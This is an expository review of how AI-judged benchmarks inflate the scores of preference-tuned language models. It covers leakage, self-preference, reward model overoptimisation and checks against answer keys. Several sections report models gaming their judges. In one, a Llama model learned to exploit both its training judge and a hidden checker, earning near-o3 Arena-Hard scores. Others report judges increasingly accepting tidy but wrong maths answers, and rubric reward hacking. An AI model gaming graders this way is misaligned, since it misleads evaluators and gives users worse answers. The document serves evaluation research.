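Regrading by an unrelated judge is still a useful check. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), GPT-5.4 supplied the training signal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then regraded the Qwen students. The absolute scores changed, but under both new judges the new training method still beat an adapted rival method, and both methods beat the base model. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though a preference shared by all three judges still could.

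### What the judges respond to

Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise their own students' answers, which might explain why they favour them. They asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on the judge's output, or which of two answers did. The judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time, roughly as often as guessing or less. BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained as a classifier, identified which of the three teachers was behind an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The students' answers therefore carry a recognisable trace of the teacher, which may influence the judges' decisions even though the judges can't reliably identify its source.

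To find out what the trace consists of, the researchers had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available as a judge, so they used Gemini 2.0 instead.

| Answers compared | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
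| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style or format cut leakage by almost half for the first pair of judges and by about a quarter for the second. Some of that reduction may come from the rewriting itself, because passing all the answers through one model makes them more alike, whatever the model was told to remove. At least half of the leakage remained after each edit, and it could come from style that the rewriting missed or from differences in content, such as which points an answer includes. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming, as one would expect if it depends mainly on taste.

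Li and colleagues also looked for a way to correct the judge. They collected answer pairs that people had already compared, each with one answer from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Their measure, error bias, subtracts one error rate from another:

$$\text{error bias}=\frac{\text{pairs where people chose the other model but the judge chose the student}}{\text{pairs where people chose the other model}}-\frac{\text{pairs where people chose the student but the judge chose the other model}}{\text{pairs where people chose the student}}$$

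The error bias is zero when a judge errs equally often in both directions. Without any correction, it was 17.8 percentage points. Warning the judge against favouritism did not reduce the bias, which was 18.3, and asking the judge to reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6. Paraphrasing raised it slightly, to 18.7, which fits poorly with the rewriting experiment.

The method that worked, contextual calibration, cut the error bias to 7.3. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar cases and uses that estimate to adjust new verdicts. Applying a single correction to all cases raised the error bias to 20.7, so the bias seems to vary with the kind of question. The 17.8 points may include more than leakage, because the test had no unrelated judge for comparison. If Vicuna's answers were longer than its rivals', any judge biased toward longer answers would have made the same errors.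 This uncertainty matters little for reducing inflation, since both kinds of error distort the score.

### A fair baseline for AI feedback

Besides leakage, the choice of baseline can make a gain from preference tuning misleading. Open recipes in 2023, including Zephyr's, often used SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then preference tuning on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The second step therefore changed the training method and also brought in a better teacher.

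Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two changes. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several base models, including Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, in these ways:

- **SFT on weaker answers.** The student imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
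- **SFT on weaker answers, then AI feedback.** The student imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts. On the rest, DPO trained it on GPT-4's preferences between a GPT-3.5 answer and one of the student's own.
- **SFT on stronger answers.** The student imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference tuning.
- **SFT on stronger answers, then AI feedback.** This was the second recipe with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.5 as the writer.

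GPT-4 also graded the results on AlpacaEval, with the same instructions it had used to give feedback. AI feedback added more than 10 points of win rate for most models first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, though Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback. But simply training models to imitate GPT-4 worked as well or better, and adding feedback after that brought little or no further gain. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in every role.

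This surprised Sharma and colleagues, who expected DPO to have the advantage because it trains directly for the judge's preferences. They offer a simplified example with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher works better there, because a student trained only on preferences among mediocre answers never sees a good one. This explains only part of the result, since one answer in each of their real training pairs came from the teacher.

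This evidence suggests that a fair baseline for AI feedback is a student trained to imitate the model giving the feedback, on the same prompts. When the baseline is instead a student of GPT-3.5, much of the measured gain comes from GPT-4 being a better teacher rather than from preference tuning. The gain can still be real, since a student that learns from better answers may well become a better assistant. The experiment therefore corrects the explanation of the gain but doesn't show that the score is inflated.

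Li and colleagues found far more leakage after SFT on a teacher's text than after DPO on its preferences. Sharma and colleagues' strongest baseline consists of students that imitated GPT-4 and were then graded by GPT-4. These students' scores may have been inflated more than those of the preference-tuned students, which would make AI feedback look less useful than it is. We can't tell from the study whether this happened, because the model that supplied the feedback always graded the results too. A better comparison would have an unrelated judge grade both kinds of student.

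Imitation is also a poor baseline when the student is already better than the answers it imitates. Geng and colleagues removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training. SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it slightly, to 64.5. *Olmo 3* later reported the same pattern in a reasoning model. More SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered its results on every test, but using DPO to prefer those answers over ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved its maths and coding results.

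These findings are consistent with those of Sharma and colleagues, whose students were much weaker than GPT-4 and had a lot to gain from copying it. But they show that preference tuning can add something imitation can't. They also explain why imitation didn't get a fair test in Zephyr's extra round of SFT, which used top-ranked UltraFeedback answers, many from middling models. A developer can allow for both cases by first training the best possible student through imitation, then counting only what preference tuning adds.

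### Judges' preference for their own text

Researchers have studied a related problem, self-preference, for longer. A judge with this bias overrates its own answers. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) treats self-preference as a bias of the judge and leakage as a flaw in the set-up that arises when training and evaluation use overlapping signals.

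Self-preference and leakage can push a small model's score in opposite directions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, so self-preference would lower the small model's win rate, whereas leakage would raise it. If self-preference stayed constant, its effect would largely cancel out when comparing win rates before and after tuning. But if tuning makes the small model's answers more like the judge's, self-preference may lower its win rate less, so the rate could rise even if the answers were no better.

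A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, knowledge and coding questions with known answers. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Its preference usually matched the correct answer, except on the questions it got wrong, where an independent judge would have been most useful.

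Even the 86% may not show favouritism, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, it is failing to recognise the right solution rather than favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, this failure accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

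The remaining excess varied between judges. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B still gave its own wrong answers about 19 points more support than other models' wrong answers, although this figure rests on only 50 questions. Several smaller judges showed no excess. The same objection is weaker against the leakage experiments, because confusion would not make a judge favour its own student and would pull the leakage score towards zero.

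Self-preference also persists when the judge has precise criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met specific requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. Some judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 showed the largest gap on coding tests, where it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, however, so this ratio compares small error rates. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, but some judges were harsher on themselves than on others. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

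The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers, as they do on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than when they graded answers one at a time. Separate grading might also reduce leakage, and one small study with recent judges is consistent with that. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on Claude Sonnet 5's text to coach dental hygiene students, and had five judges grade each answer separately. No judge met the study's criterion for favouring models from its own family or models trained on its family's text. But the test covered only one narrow subject with 200 scenarios, so its failure to detect leakage is weak evidence that newer judges are free of it.

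## Training against a judge with a hidden answer key as a check

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model (a network that scores answers) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained language models to score highly on those reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising.

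Their design runs an audit test during training, so researchers can see when higher scores from the judge stop reflecting real improvement. But a gold model can be wrong too. Maths problems allow a more reliable check, because each has one correct answer that a program can compare with the chat model's answer.

### Pass rate and accuracy on school maths

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran such a check on Qwen3-4B with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged each answer without seeing the answer key. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou used the key only to mark the model's final answers, on 1,319 separate test questions.

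Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the share of answers it accepted) rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Because accuracy did not improve in the audit, the retained share is about zero, regardless of which standard deviations one divides by.

To test whether DPO itself caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training using the answer key to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by about 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. Even with correct labels, this brief training taught the model little maths, so the experiment was unlikely to produce a large real gain alongside the inflated one.

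A judge's pass rate has two parts, the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts:

$$p = a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

- $p$ is the pass rate and $a$ is the true accuracy.
- $t$ is the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts.
- $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $a$ | 0.209 | 0.202 |
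| True-positive rate, $t$ | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| False-positive rate, $f$ | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Right answers accepted, $at$ | 0.201 | 0.195 |
| Wrong answers accepted, $(1-a)f$ | 0.515 | 0.723 |
| Pass rate, $p$ | 0.716 | 0.918 |

The values of $t$ and $f$ come from the first of the three runs, which is why the last figure is 0.918 rather than the three-run average of 0.938. The judge treated right answers the same way before and after training. The whole increase came from wrong answers, of which it accepted 65% before training and 91% after.

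Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer ($f = t = 1$), and it then equals $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the maximum is 0.791, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.735 after training.

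Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it when both numbers are measured on the same answers. The experiment is still informative because it shows how close two rounds of training brought the judge to the bound. Most of the gap existed before training, when the judge's pass rate was already 0.507 above the share of correct answers. That initial gap is a bias in the judge's scoring, and only the later increase of about 0.23 is inflation caused by training.

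After training, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were tidily structured but contained arithmetic errors. Correcting for length or layout would not have removed this inflation.

### When the gap is small

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by requiring a fixed answer format and switching off the model's reasoning mode, and the model got four out of five questions wrong. In a single run on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, Zhou let the model reason. Accuracy started at 0.836, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right, so there was no inflation.

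For a small model that is allowed to reason about school maths, the relevant figure is 0.086, not 0.735. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the model gave far fewer of them. Score inflation should therefore return on tasks that the model often gets wrong even with reasoning.

Zhou's programming test supports this. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved only about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. Zhou then had the model judge 16 of its own programs for each problem and took one that it rated highest. Choosing programs this way instead of at random raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.588. The share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Selection by a judge therefore inflated the score without any training.

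The result also varied from run to run. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate on GSM8K rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, so a single run could have shown severe inflation or none. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter judge that at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

In most of these runs, a small model judged itself, whereas Zephyr was trained on the verdicts of a much stronger model. A stronger judge should accept fewer wrong answers to begin with, but size alone gave limited protection. Although Qwen3-14B took no part in training the 4B model, its acceptance rate for that model's wrong answers rose from 57% to 77%.

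### Panels of judges

Zhou tested whether judges from different companies could catch errors that a single judge misses. The panel consisted of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and it accepted an answer only if all three did. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the first run, and 65% on average over the three runs. In the first run it accepted only 64% of the right answers, so its approval was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

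Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, which explains part of it. But three judges with the same error rates would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers if their mistakes had been independent. The larger problem was that Qwen and Gemma each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers, so only Llama rejected many of them.

Training the model on the panel's joint verdict made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in this training either, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Training on three judges at once seems to have produced errors that a fourth judge was also more likely to accept.

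Zhou also gives a general argument against panels. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then making the answer more plausible raises its chance of being accepted under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. The argument holds only if the judges respond to nothing but plausibility, so it would not apply to a panel in which one judge redid the arithmetic.

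### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve the question independently and reject when uncertain did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample.

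This works because a judge that reaches its answer independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, which puts the limit at 0.07. The observed false-positive rate of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the judge cannot have been working independently, regardless of its instructions.

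Zhou concludes that the order of the steps makes the difference, but extra reasoning may account for some of it. The model got about 30% of these 128 questions right when it had to answer without reasoning, but 97% when it committed to an answer as judge, so it must have been able to reason before committing.

A judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer did equally well, and Zhou also used it to train the model. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented score inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths again stayed flat.

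The remedy also depends on a capable judge. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.378 to 0.227, but raised it for the 1.7B judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. The remedy needs answers that can match exactly, which travel posts and advice don't have.

### When the hidden check is another judge

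For open-ended prompts, researchers usually use a stronger judge as the hidden check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned about the answer first and were also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

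Three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained against the judges' scores using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

With non-reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues. Most of the chat models eventually got the top score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and a list of grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b also failed to prevent it.

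Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, using judges that had no special training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using scores from GPT-4o-mini, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers as a hidden check. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge would not explain why the scores diverged. Late in training, the gap between the two judges was about 40 points for the 8B model, 47 for a 4B model and 50 for a 1.7B model, which fits the generally higher leakage in the smallest students.

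The chat models trained by the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also improved on the hidden check, scores from gpt-oss-120b, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama model trained by the 4B judge, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b instead of doing what users asked.

The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard v2.0, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama model with a judge that compared answers in pairs, and that model scored even higher. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

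| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a judge that scored single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by a judge that compared answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

By these scores, an 8B model from 2024 is almost as good as o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. This is the clearest case of inflation on a standard benchmark, because anyone who reads the answers can see that the score is wrong. It is also an extreme case, since the models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach this level and the exploit took a long reinforcement learning run to develop. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have been harder to exploit.

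The score on hard prompts also shows a limit of having the judge commit to an answer first. Arena-Hard's judge already writes its own answer to those prompts before grading, but this offers little protection when the judge can still prefer an answer that doesn't match its own.

Testing the judges on fixed answers would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the non-reasoning 14B judge scored 87.8 and the reasoning 4B judge 85.9. Yet models trained against the 14B judge received low scores from gpt-oss-120b, while a model trained against the 4B judge received undeserved high scores from it.

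A more accurate judge reduced exploitation in a study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b grading its answers against a list of criteria for each prompt. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

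But a correct reading of the criteria did not guarantee better answers. When the three frontier judges used the criteria, they preferred the model trained by the stronger judge to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. No people compared these answers, so the judges' preference for the original may be wrong. Still, the reversal is a reason not to rely on a hidden judge that uses the same criteria as the training judge.

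A judged benchmark may also miss the damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and used that judge to train Qwen3-4B. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. In one of them, it scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 33.3 after the same training without the bonus. Yet its Arena-Hard score was higher with the bonus, at 10.5 against 8.5. In another setting, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score, so the benchmark misses only some of the damage.

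Wang and colleagues also found that the model discovered a bias in roughly 70 to 120 steps when the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in poor ones, but took more than 450 steps when the feature was much more common in poor ones. If this holds generally, models will pick up neat layout and extra detail early, since both often appear in good answers.

### What carries over to DPO on a fixed dataset

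In these experiments, judges graded answers that the student model had just written. In ordinary DPO, including Zephyr's, the judge grades a fixed set of answers before training starts, and other models wrote most of them. The student therefore cannot produce a new kind of answer during training, receive a high score for it and move further in that direction. An exploit like the one Liu and colleagues found is unlikely to develop if the dataset contains nothing like it.

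In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on chat prompts, using a reward model to choose the preferred answers. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 32.0 to 39.4 when the answers were generated once at the start, and to 62.8 when new answers were generated at every step. Training on new answers also lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems with an answer key, from 47.4% to 35.0%. The main results include no maths score for the model trained on the fixed answers, so it is unclear whether its smaller judged gain came with a smaller loss in maths accuracy.

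Zhou's experiment falls between the two because it used DPO but had the model write new answers for the second round. It used only 128 questions per round, which shows that severe inflation doesn't require a long training run when the pairs come from the model's own answers. It doesn't show how much inflation to expect when the pairs come from other models' answers, as in UltraFeedback. The arithmetic of the gap applies to any pass-or-fail grading, however the model was trained, but a win rate against a baseline can't be compared directly with accuracy in the same way.

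Weaker optimisation pressure can still make a model worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods on a fixed set of human preferences. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, the win rate typically peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The 1B model deteriorated soonest and relied most on length, a simple feature that even a weak model can learn.

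These were older models on a single task, and the check was another AI judge. But the decline happened even though training used no fresh answers, so a fixed dataset is not a safeguard by itself. DPO can also push a habit far beyond anything in its data, as it did with section headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Any inflation in ordinary DPO is therefore most likely to come from exaggerated habits that the judge already rewarded in the dataset. Zephyr's developers chose the number of epochs by MT-Bench score, and without a hidden check at each epoch they could not tell whether the answers were still improving.

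## Whether judged gains appear on tests with answer keys

The Zephyr paper gives no scores on tests with answer keys for the model after SFT but before DPO, so readers cannot check its judged gain the way Koretz and colleagues checked a school district's. Later researchers have run this check on similar models by testing the same model before and after preference tuning, on both a judged benchmark and questions with fixed answers.

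### Llama 3 8B before and after DPO

The most direct comparison comes from Feuer and colleagues, who also ran the editing experiments. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench (short for Substance Outweighs Style), which has 152,380 questions in three parts:

- **World knowledge** has 22,550 questions, which also cover reasoning, maths and coding. More than half come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and another 30% from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles.
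- **Instruction following** has 740 prompts with requirements that a program can check.
- **Safety** has about 129,000 questions. Nearly half come from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

Feuer and colleagues started from three versions of Llama 3 8B, each with SFT on a different dataset, and trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback. The UltraChat version uses the same two data sources as Zephyr, but a different base model. In the editing experiments, they rewrote the answers of the DPO-trained Magpie version.

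| SFT data | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) |

The 95% error margins on single scores are 0.5 points for knowledge, about 3.5 for instruction following and 0.3 for safety. A change combines the errors of two scores, so if those errors are independent, its margin is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 0.7 points for knowledge, 5 for instruction following and 0.4 for safety.

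All three losses of knowledge exceed their margins, but none of the changes in instruction following do. The safety gain is clear for Magpie, slight for UltraChat and borderline for Tulu. Feuer and colleagues give no margins for Arena-Hard in this comparison. With 500 prompts, the margin on UltraChat's gain should be about 4 points, so all three judged gains are probably more than chance. These margins cover only the choice of questions, and a second training run on the same data might have given somewhat different changes.

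The UltraChat row needs extra caution because another table in the same paper contradicts it. That table lists an Arena-Hard score of 4.36 before DPO, which would double the judged gain, and a safety score of 46.8 after DPO, which would turn the small safety improvement into a loss. The knowledge scores are the same in both tables.

The second table also covers four alternatives to DPO, all used on the UltraChat version. The three methods with the highest Arena-Hard scores (IPO, DPO and R-DPO) had the three lowest scores for knowledge and for instruction following, and the method with the highest Arena-Hard score lost the most knowledge. ORPO raised the Arena-Hard score less, to 11.5. Its knowledge score was 23.6, slightly above the starting level, but its safety score fell to 43.1. Five methods are too few to establish a trade-off, and the differences in instruction following are within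 the margin of error.

Feuer and colleagues point out that a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues found such losses only in small models. If that pattern holds, the results matter for small models but may not apply to larger ones.

### Why the points cannot be divided

Magpie's judged gain of 22.8 points and its knowledge loss of 1.8 points can't be compared directly, because the first is measured in win rate and the second in accuracy. A slight improvement in every answer can turn many narrow losses to the baseline into wins, whereas accuracy rises only when a wrong answer becomes right. The two figures therefore don't show that the loss is trivial or that the retained share is −8%.

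Scores also vary much more between models on Arena-Hard, where the standard deviation across the six models in the table is 12.8 points, compared with 1.6 on knowledge and 2.5 on safety. Magpie's judged gain is 1.8 standard deviations, its knowledge loss 1.2 and its safety gain 2.0. The safety gain is therefore slightly larger than the judged gain in standard deviations, though much smaller in points.

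Six models are too few for a reliable yardstick, especially since three of them are the tuned models themselves, so these figures can't be used as retained shares. They do show how much the apparent size of the changes depends on the choice of units. In any units, the judged score rose and knowledge fell for all three tuned models.

### How closely the benchmarks agree

Feuer and colleagues also compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Two were Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. The other two, LiveBench and HELM, rely on known answers. LiveBench regularly adds new questions, and HELM is a large collection of tests from Stanford.

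| Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Arena-Hard agrees better with human votes than with either answer-key benchmark. Its developers designed it to match human votes, so this does not show that the judge is wrong. More surprisingly, human votes agree better with the answer-key benchmarks than Arena-Hard does. If this holds generally, the AI judge's scores reflect correctness less closely than human votes do.

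Eight models are too few to establish that, however. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, and the interval for 0.81 runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. All eight models were also strong, which tends to lower correlations because the models differ less in ability. As in Kentucky, a correlation between scores cannot show whether a gain is inflated.

Two other results from the study suggest that Arena-Hard scores depend on something the answer-key tests do not measure. Models trained on larger SFT datasets tended to score higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, but not on Arena-Hard. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of the models hardly changed. This could be because the judge rewards the same style on every subject, or because the better models are better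 at everything.

### Whether knowledge is the right thing to test

Developers use preference tuning to make a model more helpful in conversation, not to teach it facts, so a knowledge test may not measure what the tuning was meant to improve. *FocalPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, calls general leaderboard tests "somewhat unrelated" to the goals of alignment. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) argues that such tests mainly measure what a model learned in pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text.

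Both papers describe lower scores on these tests as a known side effect, called the alignment tax. In *FocalPO*, DPO raised the average leaderboard score but lowered the MMLU and GSM8K scores. The model trained with the other paper's method scored slightly higher on average than the base model across six academic tests.

Whether a flat test score is evidence of inflation depends on what developers say their method improves. A flat knowledge score would be weak evidence if they claim only clearer explanations, since a model can explain things more clearly without knowing more. But a reasoning test is the right way to check a claim of better reasoning. Feuer and colleagues found that papers relying on judged benchmarks often claim better reasoning, greater accuracy or less harm in their abstracts. By their count, 8 of 19 papers on post-training methods and datasets used only AI-judged benchmarks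 in the main text.

Instruction following is the part of SOS-Bench that best answers the objection. It was one of the four qualities that GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback, and it matters to users, who want three bullet points when they ask for three. But it is also the smallest part of the benchmark. With a margin of error of 5 points, the results are compatible with a modest improvement or with none.

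The safety tests are weaker evidence on this question. Harmlessness is a common aim of alignment, but GPT-4 did not score it, so a lack of improvement there would not show that the judged gain was false. One safety test, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons and gives credit for wrong answers, so a model can look safer because it knows less. But WMDP makes up less than 3% of the safety questions, so it cannot account for much of Magpie's gain.

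The knowledge part does not answer the objection. A model can know the answer and still mislead, although Feuer and colleagues defend this part as a measure of honesty because a model cannot tell a truth it does not know. The knowledge scores are better read as evidence that DPO made these models slightly worse at something users rely on, or at least worse at showing it in the format of these tests.

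SOS-Bench provides good evidence that these Arena-Hard gains don't reflect better knowledge, but little evidence about whether the models became better at conversation. None of its three parts measures whether an explanation is clear, relevant or pitched at the right level.

### Earlier evidence on imitation and unseen tests

Researchers found a similar gap before DPO was in use. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

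Accuracy told a different story. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| A broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned mainly style from the broad mix. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the student's.

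The study is not evidence of adaptation to an AI judge, because the students were trained by imitation rather than preference tuning, and human raters overrated them too. It does show that a small model can learn to sound like a much better one while becoming less accurate. The last row of the table is less encouraging than it looks, because ChatGPT wrote those students' 6,000 training questions from examples in the benchmark's validation set, which in effect prepared them for the test.

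Scores on answer-key tests can also be inflated if developers use the tests to choose their data and settings. To address this, *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for tuning Llama 3.1 models, used one group of tests during development and kept another unseen until the recipe was finished. The unseen tests are close to the school audit because nobody had used them to make those choices.

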